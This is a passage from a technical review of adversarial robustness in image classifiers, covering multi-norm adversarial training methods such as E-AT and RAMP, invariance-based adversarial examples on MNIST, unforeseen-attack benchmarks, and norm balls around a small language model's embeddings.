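On CIFAR-10, the method almost always used the largest step and did not collapse. At that step, its perturbations were about 1.3 times as long as FGSM's, which is further evidence that length alone does not cause collapse. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it kept adjusting the step. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18. AAER penalises attacked images that have a lower loss than the originals.

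| Training | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 1.90% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 1.89% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 35.54% | 18.56% |

The large gain on PathMNIST comes from adapting the step size to the curvature. Fixing the step size lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random draw for each colour value, with the adaptive step kept, lowered it only to 45.35%. N-FGSM's noise was enough on CIFAR-10 even at 16/255, but it failed on PathMNIST at 8/255.

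## Training one image classifier against several norms

Training against one norm can leave a network vulnerable to attacks in another, so an obvious remedy is to train against several norms at once. On MNIST, gradient masking undermined this remedy and made it hard to tell how much of the failure came from a real conflict between the norms. CIFAR-10 allows a cleaner measurement because gradient attacks on Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks are stronger than gradient-free ones, as expected without gradient masking.

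### How little the attacks overlap

If ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks found the same perturbations, training on one would also protect against the other. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) checked for this overlap on normally trained networks by running PGD in three norms and counting how many perturbations found in one norm also fit the budget for another. Their CIFAR-10 budgets were 2 in ℓ1, 0.1 in ℓ2 and 2/255 in ℓ∞, all much smaller than usual.

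| Attack norm | Also within the budget for | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ1 | ℓ2 | 4.5% | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ2 | ℓ1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 16.0% |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks never overlapped, even though, as Croce and Hein point out, most of the ℓ1 ball's volume lies inside the ℓ∞ ball. ℓ1 attacks are most effective near the corners of the ℓ1 ball, where a few pixels change a lot, and those corners lie outside the ℓ∞ ball.

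PGD tends to use its whole budget, which explains part of the result. An ℓ∞ perturbation that moves every colour value by 2/255 has an ℓ1 norm of 24, twelve times the ℓ1 budget, so it lies well outside the ℓ1 ball. The counts show that the two attacks supply very different training examples, but they don't rule out smaller adversarial perturbations that lie in both balls.

On MNIST, every allowed ℓ2 perturbation was also within the ℓ∞ budget, so ℓ∞ training should help against ℓ2 attacks. For one network trained to be provably robust in ℓ∞, ℓ2 attacks succeeded on only 2.8% of images. But the verification methods could not prove ℓ2 robustness for any of the 1,000 images tested.

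Adversarial training also changes where attacks find adversarial examples. Araujo (2021), in *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, compared the examples found by Carlini and Wagner's attack before and after training. Most had moved from inside the ℓ∞ ball to the parts of the ℓ2 ball outside it, but their ℓ2 distance from the original image had not changed.

### Two norms on CIFAR-10

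Tramèr and Boneh trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255 ≈ 7.8. They used the same "avg" and "max" strategies as on MNIST. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images, using the best attack on each image.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
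| ℓ1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Avg | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Max | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training against ℓ1 gave the network considerable ℓ∞ robustness, but training against ℓ∞ gave much less ℓ1 robustness. Testing each network only on the norm used in its training would favor the ℓ∞ network, 71.0% to 66.2%, even though its union accuracy is less than a third of the ℓ1 network's.

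If there were no trade-off between norms, a single network could reach 71.0% accuracy in ℓ∞ and 66.2% in ℓ1. Its union accuracy would then be at most 66.2%, and would equal that only if every image that withstood the ℓ1 attacks also withstood the ℓ∞ attacks. The "max" network falls 5.1 points below this limit. With 1,000 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.7-point difference between "avg" and "max" is weak evidence that either method is better. The 5.1-point gap is more likely to be real, but it too is based on one network per method.

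For the "max" network, 61.1% of images withstood both attacks, 6.0% withstood exactly one, and 32.9% withstood neither. Tramèr and Boneh take this as a hint that some images are easier to classify robustly regardless of the norm.

Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so they had enough capacity to fit it, but they were less accurate on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they failed to find features that resist both attacks.

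SLIDE, the ℓ1 attack used in training, moves only the coordinates with the steepest slopes. When Tramèr and Boneh fixed the share of coordinates it moved, the network overfitted to that attack. They solved this by drawing the share at random, between 0.5% and 20%, for each attack. The epsilon overfitting in one-step training is a similar problem, except that the network overfits to the length of the step rather than its sparsity.

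### Mixing two attacks

Union accuracy assumes that the attacker picks one norm for each image. An attacker could instead spend part of each budget, for example by adding faint noise everywhere and changing a few pixels sharply. Tramèr and Boneh call this an affine attack. It uses perturbations of the form

δ = βδ∞ + (1 − β)δ₁,

where δ∞ is within the ℓ∞ budget, δ₁ is within the ℓ1 budget, and β is between 0 and 1.

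Mixing gains nothing against a linear classifier with weights w, because the change in the score is a weighted average of the two separate changes:

w·δ = β(w·δ∞) + (1 − β)(w·δ₁).

If the best ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the correct class's lead by 3 and the best ℓ1 perturbation lowers it by 2, an even mixture lowers it by 2.5, so the attacker does better with the ℓ∞ perturbation alone.

Tramèr and Boneh extend the argument to networks that are linear within the two balls. Strictly, the network must also be linear between the balls, because a mixture of a perturbation from each can lie outside both. With two pixels and budgets of 1 in ℓ∞ and 1.5 in ℓ1, an even mixture of (1, 1) and (1.5, 0) is (1.25, 0.5), which exceeds both budgets.

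They tested mixtures on networks trained with the "max" strategy. To mix ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, their attack updated the two perturbations in turn. To mix ℓ∞ noise with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels, they tried random scaled-down rotations and shifts and ran a weaker ℓ∞ attack on each. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Dataset | Attacks | Better of the two | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
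| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and rotations | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotations | 83.8 | 62.6 |

Tramèr and Boneh conclude that mixing ℓp attacks is no stronger than choosing between them. This slightly overstates the result, since accuracy fell by 3.1 points, or about 31 images, under the mixed attack. Either curvature or the extra search a mixed attack performs could explain the fall. The network is close enough to linear that mixing adds little, but union accuracy does not quite guarantee the same accuracy against a mixed attack.

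Mixing with rotations lowers accuracy far more, and in theory the mixture has an advantage even against linear classifiers. In Tramèr and Boneh's simplified setting, a rotation swaps the strong feature with one of the weak ones, and the budget N is the number of positions the strong feature can occupy. Suppose the score is 1.1 and the best swap and the best ℓ∞ attack each lower it by 1, so neither changes the label alone. If the best swap is with the nearest position, it needs a budget of only 2. With N = 49, that leaves 96% of the ℓ∞ budget, so the mixture lowers the score by 1.96 and changes the label. The weighted-average argument fails here because reducing a rotation's budget does not always reduce its effect.

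The experiments with rotations also suggest that training itself causes some of the shortfall. On CIFAR-10, rotating an image leaves black pixels at its edges. A simple program could check for these pixels, sending images that have them to a rotation-trained network and the rest to an ℓ∞-trained one, and so achieve the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks. The network trained with the "avg" strategy did not reach that accuracy, which Tramèr and Boneh think may point to a limitation of adversarial training.

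### What two norms guarantee about a third

The set of all mixtures of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations is the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex shape that contains both. A linear classifier divides the input space into half-spaces, and any half-space that contains both balls also contains their hull. So if the classifier's label is constant across both balls, it is constant throughout the hull.

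Croce and Hein used this to work out what robustness in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ implies for the norms between them. They calculated the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the union of the two balls, and the largest that fits inside the hull:

r(union) = √( ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1) ),

r(hull) = ε₁ / √( ε₁/ε∞ − α + α² ) ≈ √(ε₁ε∞),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. The first radius shrinks as the number of pixels grows, whereas the second does not depend on it. Researchers on CIFAR-10 commonly combine budgets of 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. At these budgets the formulas give the following guarantees.

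| Where the label cannot change | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 | 0.031 |
| ℓ1 ball of 12 | 0.217 |
| Both balls | 0.218 |
| Both balls, with a classifier linear over their hull | 0.614 |

Without linearity, adding the ℓ∞ guarantee to the ℓ1 guarantee barely increases the guaranteed ℓ2 radius. A perturbation that changes one colour value by 8/255 and each of the others by about 1/255 is at the edge of both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, and its ℓ2 length is 0.218. Linearity nearly triples the guaranteed radius, which then covers the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

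Croce and Hein turned the guarantee into a training method called MMR-Universal. It penalises a ReLU network when either the decision boundary or the edge of the linear piece around a training image is closer to the image than a chosen distance in ℓ1 or ℓ∞. Like CURE and LLR, it trains for linearity around each image, but separate methods can verify the robustness of the networks it produces.

They tested the method on small convolutional networks, using CIFAR-10 budgets of 2, 0.1 and 2/255. "Proved" is the share of images that the verification methods proved robust in all three norms.

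| Training | No attack | Union, attacked | Union, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.7% | 11.4% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 72.9% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial in all three norms | 64.6% | 42.9% | 0% |
| MMR-Universal | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% |

Apart from MMR-Universal, no method tested had a proved union accuracy above 2%, including those designed to give proofs in a single norm. MMR-Universal's true union accuracy is between 35.4% and 36.2%, an unusually narrow range. Its ordinary accuracy is more than 23 percentage points lower than that of normal training.

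At these budgets, adversarial training in all three norms gave lower union accuracy than training in ℓ∞ alone. The ℓ∞ attack was the strongest of the three against the ℓ∞-trained network, so making that network more robust to the other two would have raised its union accuracy little, if at all. Whether multi-norm training helps therefore depends on which attack is strongest, which in turn depends on the budgets.

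### Training on the two extreme norms

Training with "avg" or "max" takes about three times as long as training against one norm, because each batch needs an attack in each of the three norms. Maini and colleagues' multi steepest descent also computes a step for each norm, but combines them within a single attack. SAT, a method by Madaan and colleagues, avoids most of the extra time by picking one norm at random for each attack.

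In 2022, Croce and Hein left ℓ2 attacks out of training. Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), chooses at random between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. It can also briefly fine-tune a network already trained against one norm. Training against these two norms might be enough because, if the network is nearly linear, robustness to both should extend to the convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, which contains the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5.

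Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, tested E-AT at several sets of budgets, and the results fit this explanation. At the common budgets, E-AT's ℓ2 accuracy was 67.5%, as high as that of methods that train on ℓ2 examples. When they raised the ℓ2 budget to 1.5, far above the hull's radius of 0.614, E-AT's ℓ2 accuracy fell to 25.5%, while the "max" strategy, which trains on ℓ2 examples, still reached 35.7%.

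Fine-tuning has a problem of its own. Jiang and Singh found that a network trained in ℓ∞ loses much of its ℓ∞ robustness after just one epoch of fine-tuning on ℓ1 examples. Their own method, RAMP, tries to preserve it. For each batch of images, RAMP

- generates an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 adversarial example of every image;
- computes the usual loss on whichever of the two has the higher loss, as in the "max" strategy;
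- selects the images whose ℓ∞ example the network still classifies correctly, and penalises any difference between its predictions on the two examples.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities,

Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / rⱼ),

where pⱼ is the probability of class j on the ℓ∞ example and rⱼ its probability on the ℓ1 example. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on the first and 0.3 on the second, with only two classes, the penalty is 0.53. It is zero when the probabilities agree. The aim is for the network to learn the ℓ1 examples without forgetting how it handled the ℓ∞ ones.

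When training from scratch, RAMP also uses weight changes from ordinary training. In each epoch, it trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on adversarial ones, both from the same starting weights. It then compares the two changes in each layer's weights. If they point in broadly the same direction, it adds part of the clean-image change to the adversarial one. Otherwise, it discards the clean-image change. On one ResNet-18, this added 6 seconds to a 78-second epoch.

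Jiang and Singh choose which two norms to pair by the volume of their balls, reasoning that a larger ball gives the attacker more room. At the common budgets, this rule should have led them to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 instead of ℓ1 and ℓ∞. By the standard volume formulas, a cube with the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball has an edge of 0.063, compared with 0.037 for the ℓ2 ball and 0.021 for the ℓ1 ball. The hull gives a better reason for pairing ℓ1 with ℓ∞.

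### Union accuracy at the common budgets

Jiang and Singh compare these methods on a PreActResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The figures are percentage accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs, and the last column also gives the standard deviation. The results for every method except RAMP come from Croce and Hein's 2022 paper.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
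|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 ± 0.8 |
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 ± 0.7 |
| E-AT | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 42.4 ± 0.6 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 ± 0.8 |
| Max | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 ± 0.7 |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 48.4 | 44.0 ± 0.2 |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 ± 0.6 |

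Here λ is the weight of the penalty. RAMP has the highest union accuracy, but it leads the "max" strategy from 2019 by only 0.6 points, about one standard deviation. At λ = 2, the setting Jiang and Singh chose for training from scratch, the two are level in union accuracy, and RAMP is 1.7 points more accurate on clean images. RAMP also trains faster than "max", though more slowly than E-AT.

Multi steepest descent and "max" are also level, whereas on MNIST they were 16 points apart. This fits the threshold-filter explanation, because most of the MNIST difference came from gradient-free attacks. The way the training attack combines the norms matters less when there is little gradient masking to avoid.

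In every row, union accuracy is within 2 points of ℓ∞ accuracy, so nearly all images classified correctly under the ℓ∞ attacks are also classified correctly under the other two. The methods with the highest union accuracy are more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and less robust to ℓ1 attacks than the others. Much of the improvement in union accuracy therefore comes from trading ℓ1 robustness for ℓ∞ robustness, and only a little from reducing the conflict between the norms.

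### How much of the trade-off remains

Jiang and Singh also trained a ResNet-18 against ℓ∞ attacks alone. It kept 47.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, or 48.3% when they added the step that borrows from clean training. Several networks in the table exceed 50% in ℓ1 and all exceed 65% in ℓ2, so ℓ∞ accuracy limits union accuracy. RAMP's best union accuracy is 2.8 points below the ℓ∞ accuracy of the network trained without that step and 3.7 points below that of the network trained with it. The second comparison is fairer because RAMP also uses the step.

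These gaps understate the conflict between the norms, because union accuracy depends mainly on the norm in which the network is weakest, and robustness lost in the others barely changes it. RAMP, the best compromise, has an ℓ1 accuracy of 48.3%, while SAT reaches 54.0% with the same architecture. RAMP therefore loses at least 5.7 points in ℓ1, as well as about 3 in ℓ∞.

Larger networks and extra training data raise union accuracy much more than the choice of method does. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned several public ℓ∞-trained networks at the same budgets.

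| Starting network | E-AT | RAMP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.6% | 43.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, extra data (Carmon and colleagues) | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, extra data (Gowal and colleagues) | 50.5% | 52.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16, extra data | 51.6% | 53.3% |

RAMP's lead over E-AT is clearer here, at 1.7 to 4.8 points. The comparison leaves out "max", which was E-AT's stronger rival on the small network. It also omits each network's ℓ∞ accuracy before fine-tuning. The gap of about 3 points on ResNet-18 may therefore not apply to these networks, since a network that starts with high ℓ∞ robustness could lose more of it.

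Fine-tuning a small transformer on ImageNet with RAMP gave a union accuracy of 29.1%, compared with 23.4% for E-AT, with budgets of 255 in ℓ1, 2 in ℓ2 and 4/255 in ℓ∞. RAMP's network was less robust than E-AT's in ℓ∞ (35.7% against 38.1%) but much more robust in ℓ1 (30.0% against 23.8%). ℓ1 was the weakest norm for both networks, so raising union accuracy on ImageNet meant losing some ℓ∞ robustness, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10.

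Training against several norms also helps a little against changes outside the ℓp budgets used in training. Jiang and Singh attacked WideResNet-28-10 networks with six such changes, including artificial fog, snow and elastic distortion. The share of CIFAR-10 images still classified correctly whichever of the six was applied was 19.1% for ℓ∞ training, 24.4% for "max" and 26.1% for RAMP.

More recent work does not settle whether anyone has narrowed the gap at the common budgets. *S2O* (2026) adds to RAMP a regulariser based on the statistics of the network's weights. It claims the best union accuracy so far, but at two other sets of budgets, one with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and the other with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. Changing budgets like this can affect union accuracy more than changing methods does. RAMP, for example, scores 59.1% at the first set and 37.1% at the second. Older networks also remain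 in use. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses one trained with multi steepest descent as its example of a classifier trained against all three norms.

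## When a small norm does not mean a small change in meaning

Robust accuracy counts a model as wrong if its prediction changes anywhere inside the ball, which is fair only if the correct label is the same everywhere inside it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this is often not true on MNIST. They altered digits within the usual perturbation budgets until people read a different digit, and robust models mostly failed to recognise the new one.

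They call these images invariance-based adversarial examples. Ordinary adversarial examples, which they call sensitivity-based, change the model's label while the true label stays the same. For an image x that the model classifies correctly, let f(x) be the model's label and O(x) the label people give. An image x* within the budget is an invariance-based adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x). x* must still look like a digit to people.

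### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues' attack starts from a test image, such as an 8, and searches the training set for similar images of other digits, such as a 3. It rotates each candidate by up to 20°, shifts it by up to 6 pixels, and shears and resizes it, on the assumption that none of this changes which digit it is. It then keeps the transformed image closest to the 8.

For ℓ0, the algorithm groups the pixels that differ between the two images into clusters. Changing only some of the clusters can be enough to change the digit. For example, erasing the left-hand sides of an 8's loops leaves a 3. The algorithm tries every combination of clusters and uses a generative model to choose the most convincing result. This halves the number of changed pixels, and the successful images had a median of 25 changed pixels out of 784. For ℓ∞, the attack moves every pixel as far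 towards the target image as the budget allows. With a budget of 0.3, the new strokes appear in dark grey and the unwanted old ones fade to a brightness of 0.7.

Tramèr and colleagues made 100 images for each attack, and one author also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, and half of those digits were unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

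| Change | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% | not reported |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The labellers were reliable, agreeing unanimously on 98 of 100 unmodified images. The success rates are lower bounds on how often a budget allows a change of digit, because a suitable image may exist even when an attempt fails to find one. At a budget of 0.4, a person with an image editor found far more such images than the algorithm did.

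### Robust models on the altered digits

The next table covers only images whose human-assigned label had changed, and gives the share on which each model agreed with the new label. The last column gives accuracy under ordinary ℓ∞ attacks, scored against the original label.

| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 | Ordinary attack, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% | 0% |
| PGD-trained in ℓ∞ | 56% | 0% | 16% | 92% |
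| PGD-trained in ℓ2 | 27% | 5% | 19% | 1% |
| Generative | 58% | 14% | 18% | 8% |
| Generative, rounded inputs | 47% | 0% | 8% | 77% |

The generative models are those of Schott and colleagues. The two models that best withstood ordinary ℓ∞ attacks at 0.3 misclassified every altered digit at that budget. The sample has only about 20 images at 0.3, and the undefended network also misclassified two-thirds of them. But on all three sets, the undefended network's labels matched people's more often than any robust model's did.

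Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with PGD at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people about the altered digits. This insensitivity extended to perturbations too large for the training to protect against. A network trained at 0.2 kept only 6% accuracy under ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet it already did worse than an undefended network on invariance-based examples of that size.

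The threshold filters in ℓ∞-trained MNIST networks are a likely explanation. A filter that responds only to pixels brighter than 0.3 can't detect a new stroke drawn at 0.3, although a person sees the stroke clearly against the black background. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case of a network with rounded inputs. Rounding can make an image that people read as a 1 identical to another that they read as a 4, so the classifier has to give both the same label.

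### Why a correct certificate does not help

For at least 87% of MNIST test images, a network from Huan Zhang and colleagues (2019) provably gives the original label at every point within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues found no mistake in the proof. On their 100 automatically generated images at that distance, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the images edited by hand.

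The proof shows that the network's label is constant over the ball. It assumes that the original label is correct throughout the ball. If people read an image in the ball as a different digit, the certificate proves that the network misclassifies that image.

People's labels changed for 88% of the images edited by hand, and 87% of test images have a certificate. If the 88% share holds for the whole test set, at least 87 + 88 − 100 = 75% of test images have both a certificate and a different digit inside the ball. The network must misclassify some point in each of those balls, so by this rough estimate its accuracy against an attacker who may use either kind of adversarial example is at most 25%. Certifying more images at the same budget would lower this limit.

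### A wrong feature with the best score

A network can learn to ignore real changes of digit and still do well on test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by overly robust features, which predict the label in a dataset but do not define the class. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good predictor of an 8 in MNIST, and an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.4 can barely affect it. But it is presumably a poor predictor of an 8 in handwriting generally.

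They built a simple model of this, inspired by Tsipras and colleagues. The true class is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, is +0.5 or −0.5 and always has the same sign as the class. Another, x₂, is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the class in about 95% of the dataset, but in only 50.5% of cases in the wider world. If we leave out the remaining features and a few mislabelled examples, two classifiers score as follows.

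| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞, budget 0.4 | ℓ∞, budget 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x₁) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| sign(x₂) | 95% | 95% | 95% |

With a budget of 0.99, an attacker can push x₁ past zero but not x₂. Robust accuracy is therefore higher for sign(x₂), even though pushing x₁ past zero changes the true class and sign(x₁) correctly changes its output. With a budget below 0.5, no perturbation changes the true class, and the ranking by robust accuracy is correct.

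In this model, a budget below 0.5 solves the problem, but there may be no single budget that works for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet picture of a goldfinch in which a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple. Random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. A classifier should change its label for the pineapple but not for the noise, yet any ℓ2 ball centered on the original picture includes both altered images or neither.

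A better distance would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because a classifier with that distance and one labelled example per class could label any image correctly by finding the nearest example.

As a remedy, they also tried rotating and shifting the MNIST digits during training before adding the ℓ∞ perturbation. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

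### Large changes that people ignore

A change can also have a large norm without altering the meaning of an image. If a 1 is drawn as a white line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels high, on a black background, moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. This change has an ℓ0 size of 40, an ℓ2 norm of 6.3 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1, the largest possible. The image is still obviously a 1, although more pixels have changed than the 25 that typically turned one digit into another.

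Colour changes behave similarly. Adding 0.1 to the red value of every pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph gives it a slight tint, and few people would think the subject had changed. But the ℓ∞ norm of this change is about three times the usual budget of 8/255, and its ℓ2 norm is 3.2, over six times the usual 0.5.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width. They counted an image as misclassified if any of 775 combinations of rotation and shift fooled the network. The accuracy of normally trained networks fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Networks robust to small pixel changes were not necessarily robust to these transformations, and combining both kinds of change, as Tramèr and Boneh later did, lowered accuracy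 further.

Gradient attacks using rotations and shifts were much weaker than trying every combination. The loss had many separate peaks as the angle and shifts varied, and a gradient search could get stuck at one of them. Exhaustive search is feasible because only three numbers vary, compared with 3072 in a pixel attack on CIFAR-10. A loss that is nearly linear inside a small pixel ball may not be nearly linear along a rotation, because rotating the image soon takes it outside the ball.

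### A benchmark of unforeseen attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how well robustness carries over to attacks not seen in training. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, includes an ℓ1 attack and five others that are not ℓp attacks on pixels: elastic warping, artificial fog, artificial snow, a striped texture called Gabor noise, and changes to the frequencies in which the JPEG format stores an image.

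Each attack runs at six strengths. A model's score against an attack is its total accuracy over the six strengths, as a percentage of the total for networks trained against that attack. The table gives scores for ResNet-50 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| ℓ∞ training budget | Score against ℓ∞ | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
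| 1/255 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a perturbation bound of 4/255, training for ℓ∞ robustness also helped against the unforeseen attacks. Between 4/255 and 16/255, the ℓ∞ score rose by 17 points while the mean for the unforeseen attacks fell by almost 5. An evaluator who tested only ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen the 16/255 network and missed the decline. Training in ℓ2 reached a mean score of 50.7, and training in both norms added only 0.2.

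In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues used all of ImageNet and eight attacks, none of them an ℓp attack on pixels. One, called Glitch, splits the picture into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels in each. Every attack has adjustable settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, and PGD searches for the worst settings within an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget. The benchmark still uses norms, but they measure an effect's settings instead of the change in pixels.

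A normally trained ResNet-50 averaged 1.6% accuracy against the eight attacks. Training in ℓ∞ with a budget of 8/255 raised this to 10.0%, and training in ℓ2 with a budget of 5 raised it to 13.9%. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, but its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack, where it reached 39.7% accuracy, compared with 6.9% for ℓ∞ training. Over the other seven attacks, both networks averaged about 10%.

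Some networks did well against the eight attacks without adversarial training. A large ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, averaged 19.2% accuracy against them but had 0.0% under ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, so a network can have some resistance to the eight attacks without ℓ∞ robustness. ℓ∞ robustness still helps, since an earlier version of ConvNeXt with ℓ∞ training averaged 22.3%, compared with 9.7% for a ConvNeXt of the same size without adversarial training.

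### Norm balls as a minimum test

One can accept all these results and still defend norm balls. A ball is a precisely defined set, so anyone can check whether a perturbation lies in it, different laboratories can run the same test, and a proof can sometimes cover every point in it. If the budget is too small to change what an image shows, a model that changes its label inside the ball has made a mistake by anyone's standard. A robust model therefore has to pass this test, though it may have to pass others too. As Engstrom and colleagues point out, the test requires only that images close enough in a norm look alike, even though images that look alike may be far apart.

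Jacobsen and colleagues criticise the focus on norms, but they also call norm-bounded robustness "a useful benchmark task". The proof that a perfect distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier even supports using this benchmark, because anyone who insisted on a perfect distance would have no test to use until one was constructed.

This defence holds only when the budget is too small to change an input's true class. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is too large for at least a fifth of images. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers, and other work in which changes of 32/255 blended one class into another. The usual budget of 8/255 is about a third of 25/255, and no comparable evidence is known of changes that small altering the class.

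On ImageNet, the evidence supports a budget of 4/255 better than one of 16/255. Qin and colleagues noticed parts of other objects in their attacked images at 16/255, where every method they tested had less than 8% accuracy. They took this as a reason to debate what robustness on ImageNet should mean. They did not ask people to label the images, and a faint second object need not change the right answer. But Tramèr and colleagues cite a case at the same budget in which a pattern made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. Low accuracy at 16/255 may therefore be partly due to images with no clear right answer.

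The argument for small budgets justifies testing with them, but not necessarily training a model to maximise its score on that test. Even MNIST networks trained at budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended networks were, though those examples used larger budgets. Training can therefore produce a model that passes the small-budget test but handles perturbations larger than the test allows worse than before.

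### Norms on a language model's embeddings

Text cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. A language model's input is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker either replaces a token or leaves it alone. But the model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding, and researchers can perturb that vector by a small amount in any norm.

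*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses ℓ∞ radii of 0.001 to 0.002 around the embeddings of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to extend findings about the model's inner workings from a single input to the neighbourhood around it. The paper reports that the ℓ∞ distance from each of the model's 30,522 token embeddings to its nearest neighbour is at least 0.030, with a median of 0.106. The larger radius is therefore about 7% of the distance between the closest two tokens and 2% of the median nearest-neighbour distance.

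A ball of this size around a sentence's embeddings contains infinitely many points, but only the original sentence corresponds to actual text. A guarantee over the ball is relevant if an attacker can alter the embeddings directly. It does not cover any change of wording, even a synonym or a spelling mistake, and the paper states that its perturbations do not model word substitutions. The radius would have to be about 50 times as large to reach a typical token's nearest neighbour, and the distance alone would not show whether that neighbour meant the same thing.

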